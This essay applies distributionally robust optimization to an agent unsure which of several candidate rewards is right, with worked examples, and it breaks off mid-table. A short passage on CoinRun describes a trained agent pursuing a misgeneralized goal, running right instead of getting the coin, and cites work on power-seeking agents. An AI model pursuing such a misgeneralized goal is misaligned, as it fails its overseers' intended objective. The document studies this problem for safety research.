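# How large to make a set of candidate rewards: lessons from distributionally robust optimization

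## What is being sized: distributions in robust optimization, rewards in an agent

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a branch of operations research that deals with decisions whose results depend on unknown probabilities. The decision-maker draws up a set of probability distributions that might be right, evaluates each available decision under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, and takes the decision whose worst result is best. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

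A DRO user has to decide how large the set of distributions should be. A set that is too small may leave out the true distribution, making the computed worst case of little use, while a set that is too large leads to a decision that guards against things that never happen and performs worse than it could have.

An artificial agent can face a similar problem. Suppose it has learned what to aim for from a limited range of situations, several goals fit what it learned, and those goals conflict in a new situation. The agent could guard against all of these possibilities or only the more likely ones, and it could give the unpleasant ones a little weight or a lot. DRO researchers have long studied the corresponding question about probabilities. How much of their work an agent can use depends on how closely the two problems match.

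### Why the sample average disappoints

A baker decides every evening how many loaves to bake. Her profit depends on that number and on the next day's demand, which she cannot know. The *expected value* of a decision is its average profit over all possible levels of demand, each weighted by its probability. If the baker knew those probabilities, she would only need to find the decision with the highest expected value. This problem, which Beale and Dantzig independently formulated in 1955, is called stochastic programming.

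She has only a record of, say, 60 past days. The obvious approach is to treat the record as the distribution, giving each recorded day a probability of 1/60, and choose the decision that would have earned the most on average. Operations researchers call this the *sample average approximation*, and statisticians call it empirical risk minimization.

Decisions reached this way tend to do worse on new days than on the recorded ones, even when the new days come from the same distribution. This effect has different names in finance, statistics and decision analysis. Decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*, a name that comes from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In the paper's example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each one without bias but with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three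 estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who chooses that alternative overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

The general argument is hardly longer. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state it for losses; here it is for values. Write $v(x)$ for the true expected value of decision $x$, $\hat v(x)$ for an unbiased estimate of it, and $\hat x$ for the decision with the highest estimate. Then

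$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_x \hat v(x)\big]\;\ge\;\max_x \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(x)\big]\;=\;\max_x v(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(\hat x)\big].$$

The left end is what the decision-maker expects on average, and the right end is what she gets. The first inequality holds because a maximum taken after seeing the estimates can favor those that are too high by chance. The equality holds because the estimates are unbiased. The last step holds because no decision can beat the best one, however it was chosen. So even when every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen decision can be too high on average.

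Better statistical methods will not solve this problem. According to the same tutorial, the record, taken as a distribution, already approaches the truth about as fast as any distribution with that many points can. Only more data would improve the estimate further, and it may be expensive or may not exist yet. The remaining option is to change how the decision-maker uses the estimate.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

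An early remedy, the robust optimization that Soyster proposed in 1973, dropped probabilities. The decision-maker lists the values the uncertain quantity might take and picks the decision that does best under the worst of them. The baker would plan for the worst day on her list. This method needs little information and is often easy to compute. But it treats all the listed values alike and depends only on the worst, which is why, according to Kuhn and colleagues, it can be too cautious for practical use.

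DRO keeps the worst case and moves it up a level, from values to distributions. Let $u(x,Z)$ be the payoff of decision $x$ when the uncertain quantity turns out to be $Z$. The DRO problem is

$$\max_{x}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[u(x,Z)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal P$ is the *ambiguity set*: the probability distributions against which the decision has protection. The inner minimum is the decision's *worst-case value*. One can picture a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an imaginary opponent then picks the least favourable distribution, but only from $\mathcal P$. (The DRO literature usually minimizes losses, so its formulas have the minimum and maximum the other way round.)

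Many ambiguity sets have a centre and a size. The centre is the *nominal distribution* $\hat P$, the best single estimate, such as the baker's record with probability 1/60 on each day. The size is the *radius* $r$, and the set contains every distribution whose distance from $\hat P$ is at most $r$. With a radius of zero, the set contains only $\hat P$, and DRO reduces to the sample average approximation. As the radius grows, the imaginary opponent can choose from more distributions, and every decision's worst-case value falls or stays the same. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues suggest reading the radius as the largest estimation error against which the decision-maker wants protection.

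People's dislike of unknown odds is a weak reason for an agent to look at the minimum, though it is a common justification for doing so. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix of the two. Many prefer the known urn, even though the odds on the other may be as good or better. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler built a decision theory on that kind of preference, in which people rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions.

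The 2019 tutorial also reports an axiomatic argument, which is more useful because it shows where the pessimism comes in. It puts three requirements on the ranking of decisions:

- Decisions with no ambiguity about their outcomes rank by expected value.
- A decision that does at least as well as another under every distribution in the set ranks at least as high.
- A decision also ranks at least as high as another if every distribution of outcomes it might produce is one that the other might produce too.

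Together with a mild technical condition, these requirements force a ranking by worst-case value. The result depends mostly on the requirement about possible outcomes, under which extra possibilities can never count in a decision's favour, even when they are all good. Anyone who values a chance of something wonderful when its probability is unknown will reject that requirement, and can then reject the worst-case ranking as well.

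The statistical reason for the minimum is more practical. It comes with guarantees, and there are two kinds to keep apart. Write $P_0$ for the true distribution and $\eta$ for a small tolerated probability of failure. A *coverage guarantee* is a statement about the set:

$$\Pr\big[P_0\in\mathcal P\big]\ge 1-\eta .$$

The probability here refers to the sample. Over many imaginary repetitions of the data collection, the resulting set would contain the truth in at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of them. A *performance guarantee* is a statement about the chosen decision $\hat x$ and its computed worst-case value $\hat w$:

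$$\Pr\big[\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[u(\hat x,Z)]\ge \hat w\big]\ge 1-\eta .$$

The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues calls this a bound on *out-of-sample disappointment*. Coverage implies performance, because if the true distribution is in the set, the minimum over the set cannot exceed the true value. But the minimum can also be below the true value when the set excludes the true distribution. The baker's set might, for example, wrongly exclude the true frequency of very busy days. Her profit forecast would then be too low, which does not violate this guarantee. A performance guarantee is therefore a weaker requirement than coverage, and a smaller set may be enough to provide it.

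*Conservatism* is the expected value that a decision-maker gives up by guarding against cases that do not occur. It trades off against both guarantees. Putting every conceivable distribution into the set gives a coverage guarantee with $\eta=0$, but the resulting decision will often be to do nothing. Kuhn and colleagues say in the tutorial that ordinary optimization over-promises and under-delivers while DRO does the reverse, which is true whenever the set contains the true distribution. But the performance guarantee also holds for a decision-maker who under-promises so heavily that she never takes a worthwhile risk.

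### Where several candidate rewards come from

The basic terms for the agent come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each situation and action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each situation. The *expected reward* of a policy, written $V(\pi,R)$, is the total reward it collects, averaged over the randomness in the environment.

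An agent that knew its reward function would look for the policy with the highest expected reward. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, has worked on what happens when the reward function stops being well defined. In a 2022 interview (AXRP episode 18), he explains *model splintering* as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which a goal or reward function was built. His example is the ether, which dropped out of physical theory.

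*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argues that nearly all human concepts, except mathematical ones, are bundles of correlated features, and that they splinter when those features stop occurring together. Its example is the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition because it occurred together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. An artificial police officer using the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to extend a concept beyond the point where it splinters while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

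The primer also describes a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images but had learned to detect chest drains, which are used to treat collapsed lungs. The training labels were consistent with detecting either one.

When the splintered concept is a reward, the agent has several candidate rewards. A *candidate reward* is a reward function that might be the right one, often one way of extending the learned reward to new situations. The candidates $R_1,\dots,R_K$ all agree with the training signal on the training situations but differ elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a very similar set, the *training-compatible goal set*, as the set of goals consistent with the training rewards. They assume that training leaves the agent with one goal from this set and ask what it would then do. The question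 of how large to make the set arises for an agent that has all the candidates and has not yet committed to one.

The game CoinRun gives a small example. The player starts at the far left of a level containing lava and monsters, and the only reward is for collecting a single coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the right" were the same reward. They then put the coin in random places and gave the agent no further reward information. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that just moves and jumps to the right at random. The trained agent was going right, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

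Their alternative agent first observed the opening moments of 50 of the new levels, without rewards, and used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate rewards, one for each reading. Armstrong and his co-authors then tried two versions. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two candidates and got the coin 65.42% of the time. In the other version, a human overseer looked at one picture for each candidate and said which was right, providing a single bit of information. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time.

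The gap of about six percentage points between the prudent agent and the informed one roughly measures how much hedging lowered the score in this game. The measure is rough because the score counts only coins, and the prudent agent also reaches the right-hand side. The weights of one half each were not based on any data, and the list had two entries because the algorithm produced two. Any finite amount of training is compatible with infinitely many rewards, including absurd ones such as a reward for coins in all levels except the next. Something other than the training data, usually a preference for simple or natural rewards, has to shorten the list before anyone can ask how much of it to guard against. The evidence here that an agent can produce a sensible short list comes from one game, and the authors call the experiment a good start.

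### The translation

With a list of candidates in hand, the DRO problem carries over term by term.

| In DRO | For an agent unsure of its reward |
|---|---|
| Uncertain quantity $Z$ (the baker's demand) | The reward function $R$ |
| Decision $x$ | Policy $\pi$ |
| Payoff $u(x,Z)$ | Expected reward $V(\pi,R)$ |
| Recorded sample | Resolved cases |
| Nominal distribution | The agent's weights over the candidate rewards |
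| Ambiguity set | Reward set |
| Radius | How far the weights may move |

A *resolved case* is a past situation in which the candidates disagreed and it later became known which was right. The *reward set* contains the candidate rewards, or the distributions over them, that the agent guards against. The set covers only uncertainty about the reward. $V(\pi,R)$ accounts for chance in the environment, which the agent takes as understood.

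Earlier work has treated the reward function as the uncertain quantity. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown and colleagues (2020) start from a probability distribution over reward functions and choose a policy by a mixture of its expected performance and its average performance over the worst tail of that distribution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the method to problems where the situations and actions are continuous and the dynamics unknown. As Kuhn and colleagues recount in the survey, mathematicians in finance showed around 2000 that a family of risk measures are equivalent to worst-case expectations over particular sets of distributions. The tail average and its mixture with the mean both belong to that family. So Brown and colleagues were in effect solving a DRO problem over rewards, with a set whose size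 depends on the mixing weight and on how much of the distribution counts as the tail.

Two facts make the reward version simpler than the general one. The first concerns averages. Suppose the agent puts weight $p_i$ on candidate $R_i$. Then

$$\sum_i p_i V(\pi,R_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\sum_i p_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=V(\pi,\bar R_p),\qquad \bar R_p=\sum_i p_iR_i,$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$. Expected value is linear in the reward, so a policy's value under a distribution of rewards is simply its value under the mean reward $\bar R_p$. Two distributions with the same mean reward are the same distribution as far as the choice of policy goes. CoinRun's prudent agent is an instance: to maximize the average of two candidates is to maximize one reward function that pays half for the coin and half for reaching the right.

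The baker's sales depend on more than mean demand. If she bakes 100 loaves and demand is always 100, she sells 100. If demand is 50 or 150 with equal probability, the mean is still 100, but she sells 75 on average because she cannot sell loaves she did not bake. Much of DRO is about handling the spread and shape of distributions. For rewards, only the mean matters, so a set of distributions over rewards has the same effect as the set of their means.

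The step requires the agent to behave the same way whichever reward is right. If evidence about the reward arrives halfway and the policy responds to it, the average on the left no longer reduces to a single reward function. The step also requires the agent to judge policies by expected value. Regret, a policy's shortfall against the best policy for the same reward, depends on more than the mean.

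The other fact concerns minima. An agent with a bare list of candidates and no weights might score each policy by its lowest value over the list. This plain minimum equals the minimum over all possible weightings of the list:

$$\min_i V(\pi,R_i)=\min_{p}\sum_i p_iV(\pi,R_i).$$

The lowest value a weighted average can take is its smallest term, which it reaches when all the weight is on that term. So an agent that takes the plain minimum over its list of candidate rewards is already doing DRO, with the largest ambiguity set the list allows. The nominal weights then have no effect, and a candidate weighted at one in a million constrains the policy as much as one weighted at nine tenths. A set of radius zero instead gives the ordinary expected value under the nominal weights. Sizing a reward set therefore involves two choices that are easy to confuse: which candidates go on the list, and how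 far their weights may move.

The row for the true distribution is less firm than the others in the translation. DRO's guarantees refer to the distribution that generates the data, which can mean two things for rewards. If situations of a certain kind keep recurring and the right candidate varies, the true distribution is the long-run frequency with which each candidate is right. A guarantee then applies to the agent's average result over many such situations. If there is instead one new situation with one right reward, the true distribution puts all its weight on that reward. A set that is certain to contain this distribution must include, for every candidate, the distribution that puts all its weight on that candidate, so the worst case is again the plain minimum over the candidates. Anyone who applies a DRO guarantee to rewards has to say which of the two meanings they intend.

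### Three rewards and three policies

Here is an example small enough to work by hand. An agent has three candidate rewards and three policies. Policy A is ambitious, policy B is more careful, and policy C is to do nothing. The agent has 80 resolved cases, in which $R_1$ was right 48 times, $R_2$ 24 times and $R_3$ 8 times, so its nominal weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (The 80 cases are simply given for now, although it is doubtful where a real agent would get them.)

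| | $R_1$ (0.6) | $R_2$ (0.3) | $R_3$ (0.1) | Mean | Minimum over $R_1$, $R_2$ | Minimum over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −10 | **7.4** | **8** | −10 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

The agent takes A if it maximizes expected value. It also takes A if it guards only against $R_1$ and $R_2$, since A is the best policy under both. If it adds $R_3$, A's worst-case value drops from 8 to −10, B's drops from 6 to 2, and the agent does nothing. It would do nothing even if $R_3$ had been right in one case out of 80, or in none, as long as $R_3$ stayed on the list. If the nominal weights are correct, doing nothing lowers its expected reward by 4.4.

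The example assumes that values can be compared across rewards, which matters more to the minimum than to the mean. Suppose we add 20 to every value in the $R_3$ column. $R_3$ still ranks C above B above A. Every mean rises by 2, so A still has the highest mean. But the minimum over the three rewards is now 8 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, so the minimum selects A as well. Making C worth 3 under every reward sets a common reference point, so that each candidate reward measures policies against doing nothing. Without some such convention, a plain minimum over rewards depends on arbitrary constants.

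The agent must also choose one of A, B or C, rather than randomize between them. In DRO a random choice can sometimes do better than any fixed one. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), cites a paper by Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann on when this happens, and the 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues omits the subject as too advanced. Randomizing would not change either of the two minima in the table. Under $R_3$ no policy is worth more than 3, so no random choice among the policies can have a minimum above 3. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ alone, A is already best under each.

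B is never the best policy, by the mean or by either minimum, although it looks like the sensible compromise. It gives up a few points when $R_1$ or $R_2$ is right and avoids the disaster when $R_3$ is. A small change in the counts would put B ahead of A on expected value. If $R_1$ had been right in 43 of the 80 cases, $R_2$ in 22 and $R_3$ in 15, B would have a mean of 5.79 against A's 5.70. As long as $R_1$ and $R_2$ keep their two-to-one ratio, B has the highest mean whenever the weight on $R_3$ is between about 0.18 and 0.79.

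Changing which rewards are on the list cannot lead the agent to choose B. Suppose that exactly one reward is right in the new situation and that the agent trusts its weights. The list of $R_1$ and $R_2$ then contains the right reward with probability 0.9. If the agent requires 90% coverage, it uses that list and takes A, but if it requires 95%, it has to add $R_3$ and takes C. No coverage level in between leads to B, because a candidate is either off the list or on it, and once it is on the list the worst case can give it any weight up to 1. To choose B, the agent needs a set in which the weight on $R_3$ can rise well above 0.1 but not all the way to 1.

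## Sets defined by means and covariances

One way to let the weight on $R_3$ move only part of the way is to limit how many standard deviations the mean of the uncertain quantity may lie from its estimate. DRO researchers call the resulting set a *moment set* because it restricts the mean and variance, which come from the first two moments of a distribution. The rest of the distribution's shape is left open.

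### The set and its two constants

The standard version comes from Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*. Let the uncertain quantity $Z$ have $d$ components. Write $\hat\mu$ for its sample mean and $\hat\Sigma$ for its sample covariance matrix, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. The set contains every distribution $P$ on the possible values of $Z$ that meets two conditions:

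$$(\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_P[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma .$$

The first condition confines the mean to an ellipsoid centered on the sample mean $\hat\mu$. The ellipsoid is longer in directions where the sample varies more. The second condition limits the average squared distance from $\hat\mu$ in any direction to $\gamma_2$ times the sample variance in that direction. Suppose the baker's recorded demand has a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 40. Then $\gamma_1=0.04$ allows any mean between 92 and 108, because $\sqrt{0.04}\times 40=8$, and $\gamma_2=1.5$ allows an average squared distance from 100 of up to 2,400, which is 1.5 times the recorded variance of 1,600.

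Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples*, restate the theorem that fixes the two constants. It assumes bounded support: no possible outcome lies more than $b$ standard deviations from the true mean, measured with the true covariance matrix. For $N$ independent observations and a tolerated failure probability $\eta$, define

$$\alpha=\frac{b^2}{\sqrt N}\Big(\sqrt{1-d/b^4}+\sqrt{\ln(4/\eta)}\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac{b^2}{N}\Big(2+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\eta)}\Big)^2 .$$

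The constants are then

$$\gamma_1=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta},\qquad \gamma_2=\frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

and the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$. The theorem also requires $N>b^4\big(\sqrt{1-d/b^4}+\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)}\big)^2$, and the formulas make sense only when $\alpha+\beta<1$. For large samples, $\gamma_1$ falls towards 0 in proportion to $1/N$, while $\gamma_2$ falls towards 1 more slowly, with an excess proportional to $1/\sqrt N$.

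Without the bound $b$, an outcome too rare to appear in the sample could be extreme enough to move the mean a long way. However, the required number of observations grows with the fourth power of $b$.

### What more data cannot remove

With unlimited data, $\gamma_1$ reaches 0 and $\gamma_2$ reaches 1, but the set still contains every distribution with the true mean and a covariance no larger than the true one. These distributions can have many different shapes, and the imaginary opponent can choose any of them.

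This can reduce the baker's profit however long her record of demand is. Suppose a loaf costs her \$1 to bake and sells for \$5, and true demand is 20, 100 or 180 loaves with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 40. If she knew the whole distribution, she would bake 100 loaves and earn \$350 a day on average. If she guards against every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, she bakes 130. The worst such distribution for 130 loaves has demand of 80 with probability 0.8 and 180 with probability 0.2, and she would average \$320 a day under it. Under the true distribution she averages \$338.75, so she gives up \$11.25 a day to guard against a demand pattern that her record has ruled out.

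Delage's talk *Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution* (2011) listed as an open question whether tractable DRO problems could be made consistent, meaning that they reach the right answer as data accumulates. The talk also gave some evidence that the moment set is useful when data is limited. In 300 portfolio experiments with 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007, the robust portfolio did better 79% of the time than one that maximized expected utility under the empirical distribution. An investor never has an endless record of an unchanging market, so the baker's problem hardly arises there. But the experiments cover one market in one period, and they concern risk-averse investors, who care about spread for its own sake.

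For rewards, the leftover distributions do no harm, because only the mean reward affects a policy's value. As $\gamma_1$ goes to 0, the set of possible mean rewards shrinks to a single point and the worst-case value of every policy approaches its true expected value. The agent can therefore drop the second condition altogether. Dropping it only enlarges the set, so the coverage guarantee survives. (The second condition can still restrict the weights on a fixed list, because moving weight to a rare candidate changes the variance too. The calculations below leave it out.)

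### The worst case as a subtraction

Let $Z$ record which candidate reward is right, so that its mean is simply the list of weights. Write $p_i$ for the nominal weights and $q_i$ for any other weights that add up to 1. The ellipsoid condition becomes

$$\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}\le\gamma_1 .$$

Now take a policy worth $V_i$ under candidate $R_i$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ under the nominal weights. Because the differences $q_i-p_i$ add up to zero, subtracting $m$ from every $V_i$ changes nothing, and

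$$\sum_i q_iV_i=m+\sum_i\frac{q_i-p_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}\cdot\sqrt{p_i}\,(V_i-m)\;\ge\; m-\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,s .$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here one of these roots is at most $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ and the other is exactly $s$. Equality holds when $q_i=p_i\big(1-\sqrt{\gamma_1}\,(V_i-m)/s\big)$, so the opponent moves weight from candidates under which the policy does well to those under which it does badly.

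The worst-case value is thus the mean minus $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ times the standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same subtraction for a mean that lies in an ellipsoid. Penalties on disagreement between reward models also have this form.

In the running example, policy A has a standard deviation of 5.87, B of 1.47 and C of 0. Bold marks the highest worst-case value in each row.

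| Multiplier $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.40** | 6.20 | 3 |
| 0.25 | **5.93** | 5.83 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | **5.47** | 3 |
| 1 | 1.53 | **4.73** | 3 |
| 2 | −4.34 | **3.26** | 3 |
| 3 | −10.21 | 1.79 | **3** |

A and B tie where $7.4-5.87k=6.2-1.47k$, at a multiplier $k$ of about 0.27, and B falls to C's value at about 2.18. Between those two points, B, the compromise that no choice of list could produce, is best. This range is wide, so the agent doesn't need to know the right multiplier precisely unless it lies near one end.

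An ellipsoid and a list can have the same coverage and still lead to different actions. Suppose only one candidate is right in a single new situation. The distribution that puts all its weight on $R_i$ enters the ellipsoid when the multiplier reaches $\sqrt{1/p_i-1}$, which is 0.82 for $R_1$, 1.53 for $R_2$ and 3 for $R_3$. A multiplier of 2 therefore covers $R_1$ and $R_2$, which gives the same 90% coverage as a list of just those two. The agent with that list took A, but the agent with the ellipsoid takes B because its set also contains distributions that put up to 0.7 on $R_3$.

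### Rewards that nobody proposed

When the multiplier exceeds 2.86, B's computed worst case drops below 2, the lowest value any weighting of the three candidates can give it. So the set must contain mean rewards that are not weighted averages of the candidates.

The problem starts earlier, at 1.84. Above that, the weights that minimize B's value include a negative weight on $R_1$, so the agent guards against a reward function that penalizes some of what $R_1$ rewards, even though nothing in its training suggested such a function.

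Requiring the weights to be between 0 and 1 fixes this. The original set already meets this condition, since it contains only distributions on possible values of $Z$, but the subtraction formula ignores it. With the requirement, B is best up to a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 2.18. At a multiplier of 3, the set contains every possible weighting of the list, so the worst-case value is the minimum over the list.

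Whether to impose this depends on how much the agent trusts its list. If the true reward may be missing, the agent might want to guard against some rewards outside the list, but probably not just the ones an ellipsoid happens to include. In one of their two models, Li and Xing offer a more deliberate way to choose. They define a core set of values and allow distributions that put probability outside it, as long as the expected distance from the core is at most a chosen limit. The core could be the candidates and their averages, but someone would still have to choose the limit and decide how to measure distance between rewards.

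### What 80 cases can support

The agent needs the bound $b$ to apply Delage and Ye's constants. A list of candidates always has bounded support, and $b$ equals $\sqrt{1/p-1}$, where $p$ is the smallest candidate weight. If the nominal weights are right, $b=3$.

With $\eta=0.05$ and $d=2$ (two weights determine the third), the theorem requires more than 685 resolved cases, and the formula for $\gamma_1$ is positive only from about 1,130 cases. The agent has 80, so the theorem gives it no set. It would choose B from about 1,200 cases and return to A at about 4,800. If a candidate's true weight were one in a million, $b$ would be about 1,000 and the theorem would require more than eight trillion cases.

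Li and Xing also treat normally distributed data, for which a less cautious calculation gives a usable answer. A classical test (Hotelling's) gives $\gamma_1=\frac{d}{N-d}F$, where $F$ is a quantile of the F distribution with $d$ and $N-d$ degrees of freedom. A record of which candidate was right is not normally distributed, but averages over 80 cases roughly are. The multiplier is 0.28 at 95% confidence, so the agent takes B, and 0.25 at 90%, so it takes A. The choice changes at 0.27, and the approximation is too rough to decide between two multipliers so close to that value, because the weight on $R_3$ rests on only eight cases.

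### Ellipsoids for uncertain preferences

Operations researchers have already put an ellipsoid around uncertain preferences. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, consider a person whose utility function varies from one occasion to the next. In their example, a shopper chooses between two jackets. The first is worth 0.9 to her under one utility function and 0.4 under another, while the second is worth 0.5 under both. If nothing is known about how often each function applies, the second jacket has the higher worst-case value, so she buys it. If past purchases show that the first function applies at least half the time, the first jacket's worst-case value rises to 0.65 and she buys that one.

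In the full model, a utility function is a chain of straight segments, and the increases along the segments form a random vector of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The payoff is linear in this vector, so only its mean matters, just as with rewards. The set contains all distributions whose mean lies in an ellipsoid around the sample mean. The rule for its size is

$$\gamma_N=\frac{32\,e^2\,\ln^2\!\big(1/(1-\sqrt{1-\eta})\big)}{\lambda N},$$

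where $\lambda$ is the smallest variance that the vector, without its redundant last component, has in any direction. It applies for $\eta$ below about 0.25 and once $N$ exceeds a threshold that the theorem does not specify.

This rule is very cautious. For 50 observations, two free components and only 75% confidence, Hu and colleagues get $\gamma_N=70$, a multiplier above 8. The normal approximation would give a $\gamma_1$ of about 0.06. At 95% confidence, the agent with 80 resolved cases would get a $\gamma_N$ of about 900, a multiplier of 30. A multiplier of 3 already includes every weighting of its list, so guaranteed coverage would return the agent to using the plain minimum and doing nothing.

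Hu and colleagues consider such a set too conservative in practice and say that the literature lacks a practical way to size an ellipsoid for a given sample. They prefer a *bootstrap*, in which they draw many new samples with replacement from the recorded one, measure how far each new mean is from the original, discard the most outlying fraction $\eta$, and use the region spanned by the rest. The resulting sets are much smaller, but their coverage is only approximate, and resampling cannot reveal a preference that never appeared in the record.

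### Surprises in both directions

A moment set suits an agent that trusts the average and spread of its candidates but little else about them. But the spread, like the plain minimum, depends on the common reference point. For example, adding 20 to every value under $R_3$ would make the standard deviation 6 for doing nothing and reduce it to 0.92 for A.

The formula also penalizes a policy as much for doing unusually well under some candidate as for doing unusually badly. Take a fourth policy, D, worth 4.8 under $R_1$, 6.8 under $R_2$ and 24.8 under $R_3$. These values are A's reflected around 7.4, so D has the same mean and standard deviation as A and gets the same score at every multiplier. At multipliers above 0.75, the formula ranks D below doing nothing, even though D is worth more than doing nothing under all three candidates. Keeping the weights nonnegative prevents this, because D's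 worst-case value then can't fall below 4.8. But at a multiplier of 0.3, A and D still both score 5.64, even though A does disastrously under $R_3$ and D does very well.

Changing the measure of spread does not necessarily help. One of the sets in *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) uses the mean absolute deviation, which also counts deviations in both directions. *A Class of Uncertainty Sets for DRO* (Delage, 2015) includes a one-sided alternative, an upper limit on $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,Z_i-\hat\mu_i)^2]$, which counts only deviations above the estimate. For the weight on $R_3$, a limit of 0.405 would let it rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and a corresponding limit of 0.0091 on deviations below the estimate would keep it from falling below 0.09. The agent could then guard much more against having underestimated $R_3$ than against having overestimated it, but this would require choosing two sizes instead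 of one.

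## Sets defined by KL divergence

A set based on *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) can tell policies A and D apart, which the mean-minus-deviation formula could not. KL divergence measures how far one list of weights reweights another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The *KL ball* of radius $r$ around the nominal weights $p$ contains every $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le r$. Each further shift of weight away from $p$ adds more to the divergence than the equal shift before it. In the running example, moving 0.1 of the weight from $R_1$ to $R_3$ gives a divergence of 0.047, and moving another 0.1 raises it to 0.167.

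According to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers turned to such balls because, unlike moment sets, they can shrink to their centers as data accumulates. With a long enough record, the baker would go back from 130 loaves to 100.

KL divergence belongs to a family called *φ-divergences*. Each member comes from a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ and has the form $\sum_i p_i\,\phi(q_i/p_i)$.

| Divergence | $\phi(t)$ | Can an outcome with nominal weight 0 get weight? |
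|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\ln t-t+1$ | No |
| KL with $p$ and $q$ swapped | $-\ln t+t-1$ | Yes |
| Modified chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | No |
| Variation distance | $\lvert t-1\rvert$ | Yes |

The modified chi-squared divergence gives the ellipsoid of the previous section, with the weights kept nonnegative. The last column depends on how fast $\phi$ grows. If $\phi(t)/t$ goes to infinity with $t$, putting any positive weight on an outcome whose nominal weight is zero makes the divergence infinite.

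### Finding the worst weights

To find the worst weights for a policy worth $V_i$ under candidate $R_i$, put a price $\lambda>0$ on divergence and define

$$q^\lambda_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{-V_i/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_j p_j\,e^{-V_j/\lambda}.$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every $q$,

$$\sum_i q_iV_i+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^\lambda)-\lambda\ln Z_\lambda .$$

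The right side is smallest when $q=q^\lambda$, because its first term is zero only then. So the opponent multiplies each nominal weight by a factor that falls exponentially with the policy's value and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is called *exponential tilting*.

Inside the ball the divergence is at most $r$, so the policy's value is at least $-\lambda\ln Z_\lambda-\lambda r$ for every price $\lambda$. The best of these bounds is exact:

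$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le r}\;\sum_i q_iV_i\;=\;\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\sum_i p_i\,e^{-V_i/\lambda}-\lambda r\Big\}.$$

This *dual formula* replaces a search over all lists of weights with a search over one number, $\lambda$, however many candidates there are. For policy A and a radius of 0.037, the best $\lambda$ is about 26. The weights go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.53, 0.28 and 0.19, and A's value falls from 7.4 to 5.6.

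### The break-even sizes

Bold marks the best policy at each radius.

| Radius | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
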